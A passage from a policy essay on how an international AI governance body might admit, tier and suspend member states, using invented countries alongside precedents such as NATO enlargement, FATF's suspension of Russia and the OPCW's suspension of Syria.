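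The political scientist Andrew Kydd explained in 2001 how demanding entry conditions can help members trust an applicant they don't know well. He was writing about NATO, which expected applicants from Central and Eastern Europe to settle disputes with their neighbours and put their armed forces under civilian control. Hungary, which joined NATO in 1999, accepted its existing borders in treaties with Slovakia in 1995 and Romania in 1996, although large Hungarian minorities lived in both countries. A government that planned to reclaim territory would have found those treaties much harder to sign.

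A condition works as a signal if trustworthy applicants think membership is worth the cost and untrustworthy ones don't. It therefore matters who finds the condition expensive. Suppose that membership is worth 10 units to every applicant, and that a flat fee and open inspection cost them the following (all invented):

| Applicant | Cost of the fee | Cost of open inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Rich and honest | 1 | 1 |
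| Rich and dishonest | 1 | 12 |
| Poor and honest | 15 | 4 |
| Poor and dishonest | 15 | 15 |

Both rich applicants would apply if there were a fee, and both honest applicants would apply if there were an inspection. Inspection still costs the poor honest applicant more than the rich one, and if the poor applicant's cost rose above 10, the body would lose an honest member. Paying part of the poor applicant's expenses would prevent this, and inspection would be just as unpleasant for an applicant with accidents to hide.

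Investors seem to take such conditions seriously. *The Politics of Government Borrowing*, by Kalyanpur, describes research by Julia Gray, who found that markets rewarded countries applying to the European Union when they formally completed steps towards membership. This is evidence about what investors believed, not about how the countries behaved later.

Kydd also argued that although the conditions helped NATO's members trust the applicants, enlargement made Russia trust NATO less. An AI body that admitted Cassia after a strict inspection might similarly alarm Bresk if Bresk thought its rivals were forming an alliance.

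### Three tiers and two tracks

Staged membership lets a body include newcomers before it decides whether to give them a vote. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed three tiers of membership for the network of government institutes that test AI models. The paper comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

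| Tier | Who qualifies | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established AI safety institute or an equivalent | Vote, lead working groups and use everything the network shares |
| Associate | Countries whose governments have only begun to work on AI safety | Join working groups, use some shared resources and watch decisions without voting |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies with relevant expertise | Join particular projects and give advice |

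These criteria depend mainly on what a country has set up, so Cassia could become a core member by building a good institute, without first having to show years of good conduct. Core members would also need strong cybersecurity, because they would see everything the network shares. To qualify, Dunmere would have to create an institute it hardly needs. Adan and colleagues recognise that it would be wasteful for every country to create its own institute and mention regional institutes as an alternative. Dunmere and its neighbours could share one, though they would then have to agree on its positions.

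Adan and colleagues also suggest the associate tier for countries that do substantial safety work but that core members are reluctant to work with closely, perhaps because of weak cybersecurity or geopolitics. They suggest admitting particular Chinese researchers and organisations as associates or observers too. This is sensible diplomacy, but it puts beginners and distrusted rivals in the same tier. A beginner can move up by setting up an institute, while a rival may never be able to do enough. Each associate should at least know whether it is in the tier because of inexperience or distrust.

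Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, proposed dividing the international AI summits into two tracks by subject. Track 1 would deal with the governance of the most advanced AI. Its membership criteria could include a country's AI capabilities, jurisdiction over leading developers, expert talent and regulations. The organisers would review these criteria periodically. Track 1 members would choose the summit hosts, and only they could bid to host. Track 2 would discuss how AI can serve the public interest. The host or a committee of Track 1 members would invite a wider group of countries to take part in it.

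A small first track would probably reach agreements faster. But under these criteria, Dunmere would discuss AI's benefits on Track 2 while other countries discussed the dangers AI poses to Dunmere on Track 1. Dunmere's claim to take part comes mostly from those dangers, so the criteria would put it on the less important track. Letting Track 2 countries choose a few of their members to sit on Track 1 would reduce this problem without slowing agreements much.

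A capability test can also determine how many votes each member has. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, proposed this in *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*. The founding members would be the G20 group of major economies and any other state that is home to an AI developer above a certain size. States would together hold twice as many votes as companies. They would divide their votes in proportion to the number of large developers in each state, with at least one vote each.

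Suppose Aldany has six such developers, Bresk has four and Cassia has one, there are no other members, and each company has one vote. The companies then have 11 votes and the states have 22, of which Aldany gets 12, Bresk 8 and Cassia 2. If Aldany and its companies vote together, they have 18 of the 33 votes and can outvote everyone else. Dunmere, which is home to no large developer and isn't in the G20, is not a full member. The formula also gives a small state a reason to attract a frontier developer, whether or not it can supervise one.

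### Reserved seats and paid assessments

Some organisations reserve places for countries that would otherwise have little influence. The Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in poorer countries, gives developing countries 12 of its 24 board seats, including one for the least developed countries and one for small island states. An AI body could reserve seats for states that have no frontier developers.

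One problem with regional seats is that a single seat may have to represent very many countries. Two of the 24 directors on the IMF's board represented more than forty countries in sub-Saharan Africa until November 2024, when the IMF added a third director for the region. Regional groups can also waste their seats by rotating them without regard to merit, as they often do at the Human Rights Council.

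The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood products, divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers that have equal voting power however many members each has. An AI body could have one chamber for states with frontier developers and another for states without them, and require a majority in both to approve a dangerous run. This would prevent fifty small states from outvoting the few that understand the technology, while also preventing those few from imposing a risk on the rest.

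A seat doesn't help a country that can't afford to send anyone or to document its conduct. Adan and colleagues propose joint funding so that members with few resources can take part in working groups, and the same fund could pay for assessments. The money should come from compulsory dues, because if Aldany paid for Dunmere's assessment directly, Dunmere might hesitate to vote against Aldany's next training run.

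The people who help an applicant prepare should also be independent of those who judge it. An assessor who has spent six months fixing Dunmere's record-keeping will be reluctant to fail it. The Advisory Centre on WTO Law is a precedent from trade law. It has given developing countries cheap legal help since 2001 and is separate from the panels that decide disputes.

### Certifying what a country does now

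Inspection of present practice avoids much of the problem of short records. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, explained how an international organisation would award the certificates described earlier, which protect a country from restrictions on trade in AI products and chips:

1. The organisation and national regulators agree on minimum standards for AI developers, data centres and the regulators themselves.
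2. Each country writes the standards into its own law. For example, it might require a licence for any model whose training uses more than 10^24 calculations, a threshold that would change as the technology improves.
3. The organisation checks whether the country has adopted the rules and is able to enforce them reliably.

National regulators would deal with companies directly, which should make it harder for foreign governments to use inspections to steal secrets. Countries without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. Cassia might be certified within a year or two of founding its regulator, and Dunmere could join cheaply. The proposal gives board seats to states with and without frontier AI.

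However, a country that is able to enforce a rule may be unwilling to enforce it against a national champion. Cassia's regulator may have excellent staff and still give in to pressure from the finance minister. Inspectors are also likely to see a country at its best, much as governments imposed the fewest payment restrictions in the year they accepted the IMF's rules. Surprise visits and a sample of real licensing decisions would help. Dunmere would have no licensing decisions to sample, so a certificate would be weak evidence of how it might vote on someone else's run.

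Certification could also burden small countries. Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some lead time, a country might have to impose the trade restrictions on uncertified countries to be certified itself. This would make the system stronger, because a government would have to take deliberate steps to avoid enforcing it. But if Dunmere's hospitals ran on software from Bresk, and Bresk was uncertified, Dunmere would have to replace the software or lose its own certificate.

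### Do lower tiers become permanent?

Probation can work for a small state. Timor-Leste applied to join the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in 2011. Some members doubted that one of Asia's poorest countries had enough trained officials to attend hundreds of meetings a year. The association made it an observer in 2022 and, in 2023, gave it a list of steps to complete before joining. Timor-Leste became a member in October 2025. Most of the fourteen-year wait came before it received the list.

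North Macedonia became a candidate for the European Union in 2005 and changed its name in 2019 to end a dispute with Greece. Bulgaria then blocked its progress over questions of history and language. North Macedonia has now been a candidate for more than twenty years, largely because each member state can add its own demands.

Existing members may benefit from keeping newcomers on probation. In Friedman and Resnick's model, established players gain from newcomers' probation, which wastes less than a probation in which nobody gains. An AI body could similarly have newcomers open their laboratories to other members' inspectors a year before they can inspect those members' laboratories. But the members who decide when the year ends would then benefit from extending it.

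A body can limit this by fixing the evidence and the review date in advance. A newcomer that meets the standard should move up automatically unless, say, two-thirds of the members vote against it and publish their reasons. If the inspectors miss the date through no fault of the newcomer, it should move up provisionally. A careless state can behave well just long enough to be promoted, so the period before review shouldn't be too short.

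### One rule for the four applicants

Suppose that the AI body admits its first applicants on 1 January 2028 under the following rule. (The rule, its dates and its thresholds are all invented.)

Every member may attend, speak, help to write the safety tests and object to a training run. Objections from a fifth of the members block the run. A state may vote to approve runs only if its delegates judge at least fifteen of twenty practice cases correctly and inspectors find that the accident reports of any developers it has match the companies' own logs. Reading the full technical files outside the body's offices requires a separate security audit, because a state that is honest about accidents may still be careless with secrets.

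| Applicant | Rights on 1 January 2028 | Evidence for the next step | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldany | The basic rights and a vote to approve runs; reads files at the body's offices | A security audit, to receive files at home | 1 July 2028 |
| Bresk | The basic rights; sees summaries of the files | A full account of past accidents by 30 June 2028, then two years of reports that match the logs; the practice cases | 1 July 2030 |
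| Cassia | The basic rights; reads files at the body's offices | One year of reports that match the logs; the practice cases | 1 January 2029 |
| Dunmere | The basic rights; reads files at the body's offices | The practice cases, with the body paying for training and travel | 1 July 2028 |

Aldany can vote at once because it has published its accidents for years, its delegates passed the practice cases while it was applying, and inspectors could check the published accounts against the logs. Bresk's past accidents don't count against it if it reveals them by the deadline, since penalizing it for them would give it a reason to keep hiding them. Bresk still waits longest because inspectors have to find out whether its reporting has changed. Cassia has done nothing wrong but waits a year because it is new.

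Dunmere has no reports to check, so assessors have to rely more on the practice cases. They would write these from simulated runs and would know which ones were dangerous. Suppose that half of all delegations are right 80 per cent of the time and half 65 per cent. A delegation that gets at least fifteen of the twenty cases right then has a 77 per cent chance of being in the better group. This is modest evidence, but the exercise takes few resources and the body can repeat it every year. About one in five of the better delegations would fail by bad luck, so delegations should be able to try again soon.

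The practice cases can't show whether Dunmere would sell its vote, for example in return for cheap computing power from Aldany. Requiring every member to publish the reasons for each vote would make selling votes riskier, although a well-paid delegate could probably invent plausible reasons.

Dunmere, which has never trained a model, can vote to approve runs six months before Cassia can. Cassia might also object to this, but Dunmere has no developers whose accidents it could hide, and it would not gain directly from a weak safety test.

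Suppose Bresk's most careless developer moves its staff and models to Cassia in October 2028 and takes a new name. The register of owners, managers and models identifies the company, so it keeps its old record. Under the rule, Cassia must wait for a year of matching reports from that company too, which delays Cassia's vote until October 2029. Cassia therefore has a good reason to ask who owns a company before letting it build a data centre.

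## What should happen when a member's conduct worsens?

Cassia should have its vote by the end of 2029 if its companies' reports keep matching their logs. An entry test can't deal with two risks after that. Cassia will have less reason to be careful once it has the vote, and it might elect a new government that dismisses the regulator whose honesty earned the vote.

Russia's membership in the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use exports is a real example. The members agreed in 1995 to form the group, which replaced a Cold War committee that had kept Western technology from the Soviet bloc. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, they also wanted to remove obstacles to Russia's trade in high technology. The United States accepted Russia as a founder after Russia promised to sign no new arms contracts with Iran. Russia withdrew the promise in 2000, but by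 then it was a full member and the others could not revoke its membership.

Many founders, such as those of China's new AI organisation, don't have to make a promise. Some bodies, such as the Global Partnership on AI, require members to keep meeting the entry conditions but have no published penalty for failing to do so.

### Losing an election

The mildest sanction is defeat in an election, where a state loses its seat without any finding of guilt. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans these weapons, and its members elect a 41-seat Executive Council for two-year terms. Russia lost its seat in 2023, when it received 65 votes and needed 66. By November 2026 its support had fallen to 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* by the Russian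 state news agency TASS.

Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat* reports that Ukraine's foreign minister welcomed Russia's failure to join the OPCW Executive Council because he believes a state that violates the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot oversee it. In TASS's *EU, NATO members interfering in OPCW Executive Council elections*, a Russian envoy objected that EU and NATO members were interfering in eastern Europe's choice of representatives, and warned that any state could now demand a vote against a regional nominee it disliked. His concern is reasonable, since a majority could use the same method against a state that is merely unpopular. But states with terrible records have won seats on the Human Rights Council because the choice was left to regional groups.

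Losing a seat has fairly little effect on a state. Russia still votes in the OPCW's full conference and has to accept inspections. OPCW (2026) even lists Russia, as an observer, among the delegations that used a right of reply at a council meeting. Elections are also slow to remove a member, since a state that starts cheating just after winning a seat can keep it for two years.

### Losing a seat or a vote in mid-term

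A body that can't wait for the next election needs a way to remove a member's rights during a term. Four cases differ in how much the member lost and how many other members had to agree.

| Member and body | Majority required | Vote | What the member lost | What it kept or still owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, Human Rights Council, 2011 | Two-thirds of votes cast | None, because nobody asked for one | Its seat | Its UN vote and its duties under human rights treaties |
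| Russia, Human Rights Council, 2022 | Two-thirds of votes cast | 93 to 24, with 58 abstentions | Its seat | The same, with the right to attend as an observer |
| Syria, OPCW, 2021 | Two-thirds of votes cast | 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions | Its vote and the right to stand for the council or hold office | Attendance and all its duties |
| Russia, Financial Action Task Force, 2023 | Consensus | None | Meetings, documents and a say in decisions | The standards, its dues and its place in a regional group |

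Abstentions don't count towards the two-thirds majority, so it is easier to reach than it looks. Suspending a member of the Human Rights Council can take as many as 129 votes, but 78 would have been enough to suspend Russia because 58 countries abstained and 18 didn't take part. Fewer countries voted to suspend Russia than the 97 it would have needed to win a seat. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported a similar pattern in the OPCW's vote on Syria, in which 136 of the 193 members voted or abstained. A small state that depends on the accused member for gas or loans can abstain and let the others act.

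The UN General Assembly suspended Libya from the Human Rights Council within two weeks of Muammar Gaddafi's forces firing on protesters. By then the Arab League had already suspended Libya, and some Libyan diplomats had turned against Gaddafi. Losing the seat did not restrain him, and the fighting continued until rebels with NATO air support overthrew him. In November 2011 the Assembly restored Libya's seat by 123 votes to 4, although the UN was reporting that armed groups held thousands of people without trial. The new authorities got the seat back because they had replaced Gaddafi, before anyone could know whether they would behave well.

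Immediately after the 2022 vote, Russia announced it was leaving the Human Rights Council. The council's investigators kept gathering evidence about the war without Russia's cooperation.

### Russia and the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) restricted Russia's participation in stages. In 2022, members took away Russia's leadership roles and excluded it from decisions and peer reviews, according to *FATF suspended russia's membership* by AVELLUM, a law firm that acted for Ukraine. In February 2023, they suspended its membership. Russia can no longer attend meetings, read members' documents or comment on FATF's work, except on whether it has corrected faults in its own controls, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *FATF Suspends the Russian Federation's Membership* (2023).

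FATF's *Mandate* (2019) leaves decisions on membership to the plenary, which decides by consensus. A single objection doesn't appear to be enough to block a decision, though, so Russia probably didn't have a veto. When members were considering Pakistan's listing, press reports said that it would take at least three of them to stop it.

The suspension doesn't seem to have improved Russia's conduct. A year later, FATF (2024) expressed concern about ransomware and about Russia's growing financial links with countries subject to FATF countermeasures. The suspension was still in force in June 2026 (FATF, 2026). Members consider at each plenary whether to lift it, but their 2023 statement didn't list any steps Russia could take to end it.

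Ukraine also asked FATF to put Russia on its blacklist, which would have pushed banks worldwide to treat Russian business as high-risk. Paul O'Donoghue, citing Reuters, wrote that China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were among the members that rejected this in October 2024. FATF's president told AML Intelligence that listing is a separate process based on faults in a country's financial system. The suspension was mainly a response to the war. Russia has therefore lost its influence over FATF's rules, but not the access to foreign banks that a blacklisting would threaten.

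The threat of losing membership may work better than the loss itself. In 2010, FATF's evaluators found serious faults in Brazil's rules on terrorist financing. FATF complained publicly from 2016 and raised the matter as a membership concern in June 2019, according to the Eurasian Group's *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 16-18 October 2019* (2019). Brazil passed a law on freezing terrorists' assets in 2019. Brazil wanted to remain a member and could meet the demand by passing a law, whereas Russia would have had to end a war.

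### Syria's vote and its return

The OPCW came closest to taking away a member's vote and leaving everything else in place. Its investigators concluded in April 2020 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah three years earlier. The members then followed a procedure set out in the Chemical Weapons Convention, as recorded in OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021):

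1. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used in the attacks and the places that had made them, declare any other chemical weapons, and correct its original declaration.
2. In October the director-general reported that Syria had done none of this.
3. In April 2021 the full conference suspended Syria's voting rights until the director-general reported that it had completed every step.

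While suspended, Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). It also had to keep accepting inspections and filing reports, including a monthly report it sent five years into the suspension (OPCW, 2026). But Bashar al-Assad's government did not fully disclose its chemical weapons. In November 2023 the members found that Syria still possessed them and agreed to restrict transfers of chemicals to it (OPCW, 2023).

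Syria's cooperation improved only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government opened sites and archives to inspectors, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, as Newsday reported. On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Sixty-six other states co-sponsored Qatar's proposal to do so, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

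Under the original condition, Syria would still have been ineligible for reinstatement, because 19 of the 26 issues inspectors had raised remained open. But the members had changed the condition the previous November. OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) allowed the Executive Council to decide "taking into account any progress made" and stated that this set no precedent.

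Relaxing the condition was probably right. A government that opens its predecessor's archives will find more violations, so requiring it to close every issue first would penalize it for looking. But the next suspended state will surely ask for the same exception, whatever the members said about precedent. The members could have avoided this by making full access and prompt disclosure the condition from the start.

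### When the accused member has a veto

The Wassenaar Arrangement has no comparable way to act against Russia. The four main export-control groups all decide by consensus, and Russia takes part in three, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*. An analysis quoted by WorldECR (2024) concludes that Russia would neither vote for its own removal nor leave, because membership lets it veto controls that could harm its interests. New members also need the approval of every current member, so if China applied, it would need the approval of all 42, including Russia, according to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026).

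The other members have started to act outside the group. In 2022 and 2023 they discussed controls on quantum computers and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). When Russia blocked a consensus, many of them adopted the controls under their own laws, as described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Are new US export controls rules on chips and other critical tech*.

CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* treats these national controls as an early step towards a new group without Russia. A US framework from September 2024 gives other countries a reason to adopt equivalent controls, because American companies can then ship certain items to them without a licence.

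The European Union's control list had largely copied what the consensus groups agreed, so the EU had to change its practice. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reports that ministers wanted to add controls that only Russia was blocking. In September 2025 the European Commission added quantum technology, equipment for making and testing chips, and advanced computing circuits to the list, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025).

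Under this workaround, governments may word their controls differently, so buyers can look for the loosest version and exporters have to follow several. Members have also struggled to define fast-changing technologies precisely enough to control them, so Russia isn't the only cause of delay. Members of an AI body would have an even weaker fallback, because a government acting alone can refuse an export but can't stop another country's training run, except perhaps by cutting off its supply of chips.

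Taking away only the accused member's vote may not be enough. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if a state seriously breaches a treaty, the other parties can suspend or end the treaty with it by unanimous agreement. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Suspension and expulsion of states from international organisations* (2023) notes that some experts would use this rule to expel a member of a treaty-based organisation. The rule wouldn't help in Wassenaar, which has no treaty, and in other bodies a single ally of the accused could block the expulsion.

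Suppose that each of 41 other members has an independent 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of protecting the accused. A unanimous vote against the accused would then succeed only about 12 per cent of the time, while a two-thirds vote would almost always succeed.

The European Union has faced this question with Hungary. It can suspend a member's vote only if all the other governments first find a serious and persistent breach of the EU's values, and for years Poland's government, which faced the same procedure, promised to block such a finding against Hungary. The EU got further by withholding money. In December 2022 its governments froze 6.3 billion euros for Hungary by qualified majority, while the Commission withheld larger sums. Hungary then reformed its courts, and in December 2023 the Commission released about 10 billion euros of what it had withheld. Critics suspected a bargain,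 because the release came on the eve of a summit where Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, could veto decisions on Ukraine.

### Which members get suspended

Political scientists have studied suspension mainly as a response to political backsliding, such as a coup. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2014) define suspension as a temporary loss of some or all of the benefits of membership, during which a state may still have to pay dues and meet other obligations. In *Credible Commitments?*, they argue that organisations committed to democracy suspend some backsliding members and spare others partly because the remaining members shield geopolitically important states, especially those with a lot of oil. They argue that institutional rules also affect who gets suspended.

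This is discouraging for an AI body. Chips and frontier models could protect a state from suspension as oil does, so members might be least willing to suspend the states whose carelessness could do the most damage. Russia is a partial exception. Despite its oil, many organisations have excluded it since 2022, on a scale that *Outcasting the Aggressor* calls almost unprecedented. But it took a full-scale invasion, and an AI body would want to act on much less serious misconduct.

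Suspension alone also seems unlikely to reform a government. A leader who has seized power or started a war usually gains more from it than they would lose with the seat, and damage to their reputation may not change that. Suspension could still help indirectly if it encourages other organisations and governments to impose heavier penalties.

A list of suspensions makes the threat of suspension look weaker than it is, because it leaves out states that gave way earlier, as Brazil did. Organisations suspend the members that have already ignored their warnings, and Gaddafi, Assad and Vladimir Putin all kept doing what they had been doing after their countries lost a seat or a vote.

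### Keeping the inspectors

Suspending a government can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change that government's behaviour. If Bresk starts hiding accidents again, taking away its vote stops it from helping to approve a dangerous run. The main argument against suspension is that Bresk may respond by throwing out the inspectors, who are the other members' best source of information about its data centres.

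In June 1994 the IAEA's board suspended most technical aid to North Korea for obstructing inspections, and the country left the agency three days later. But its duty to accept inspections came from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a separate safeguards agreement, so leaving the agency did not cancel it. A deal with the United States that October helped keep inspectors at North Korea's main nuclear site until the country expelled them at the end of 2002.

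When the Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, people in Russia lost legal protection. Only Council members can be parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the convention stopped binding Russia that September. People in Russia can no longer complain to the European Court of Human Rights about abuses committed after that. Steininger (2021) notes that human rights systems in Europe, the Americas and Africa have been reluctant to suspend or expel members out of concern for the population and civil society.

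The founders of an AI body could therefore put the duties to report accidents and admit inspectors in a separate agreement, which would bind a state whether or not it had a vote. Access to chips would depend on keeping that agreement. The rule for suspension might then work as follows (the numbers are invented):

1. If inspectors report a serious breach, the member at once loses its vote to approve runs and its access to technical files, for 30 days.
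2. During that time it can answer the report. The suspension continues only if two-thirds of the votes cast support it, with at least half of the members voting and the accused excluded.
3. The suspended member can still attend, speak and object to runs.
4. It gets its rights back after six months in which inspectors have had full access and its developers' reports have matched their logs. Old accidents that it discloses during those months don't extend the suspension.

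Suppose that Cassia's new government bars inspectors from a data centre in March 2031, when the body has forty members. Cassia loses its vote the same day. At least twenty other members must take part in the decision to extend the suspension, and if 26 of them vote for or against, 18 votes in favour are enough to extend it. The OPCW suspended Syria nine months after its first demand, which is long enough for a developer to complete a training run.

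Letting Cassia object to runs is fairly safe because it takes a fifth of the members to block one. Taking the vote away immediately is riskier, since inspectors under political pressure could report a breach just before a close decision. Postponing that decision until the 30 days end would remove much of the temptation.

Cassia would probably let the inspectors back in, because it buys its chips from Aldany and Bresk. Bresk makes its own, so cutting off its supply would be a much weaker threat. The other members could still refuse to buy Bresk's AI products, but they might then have to replace software that their hospitals and banks rely on.
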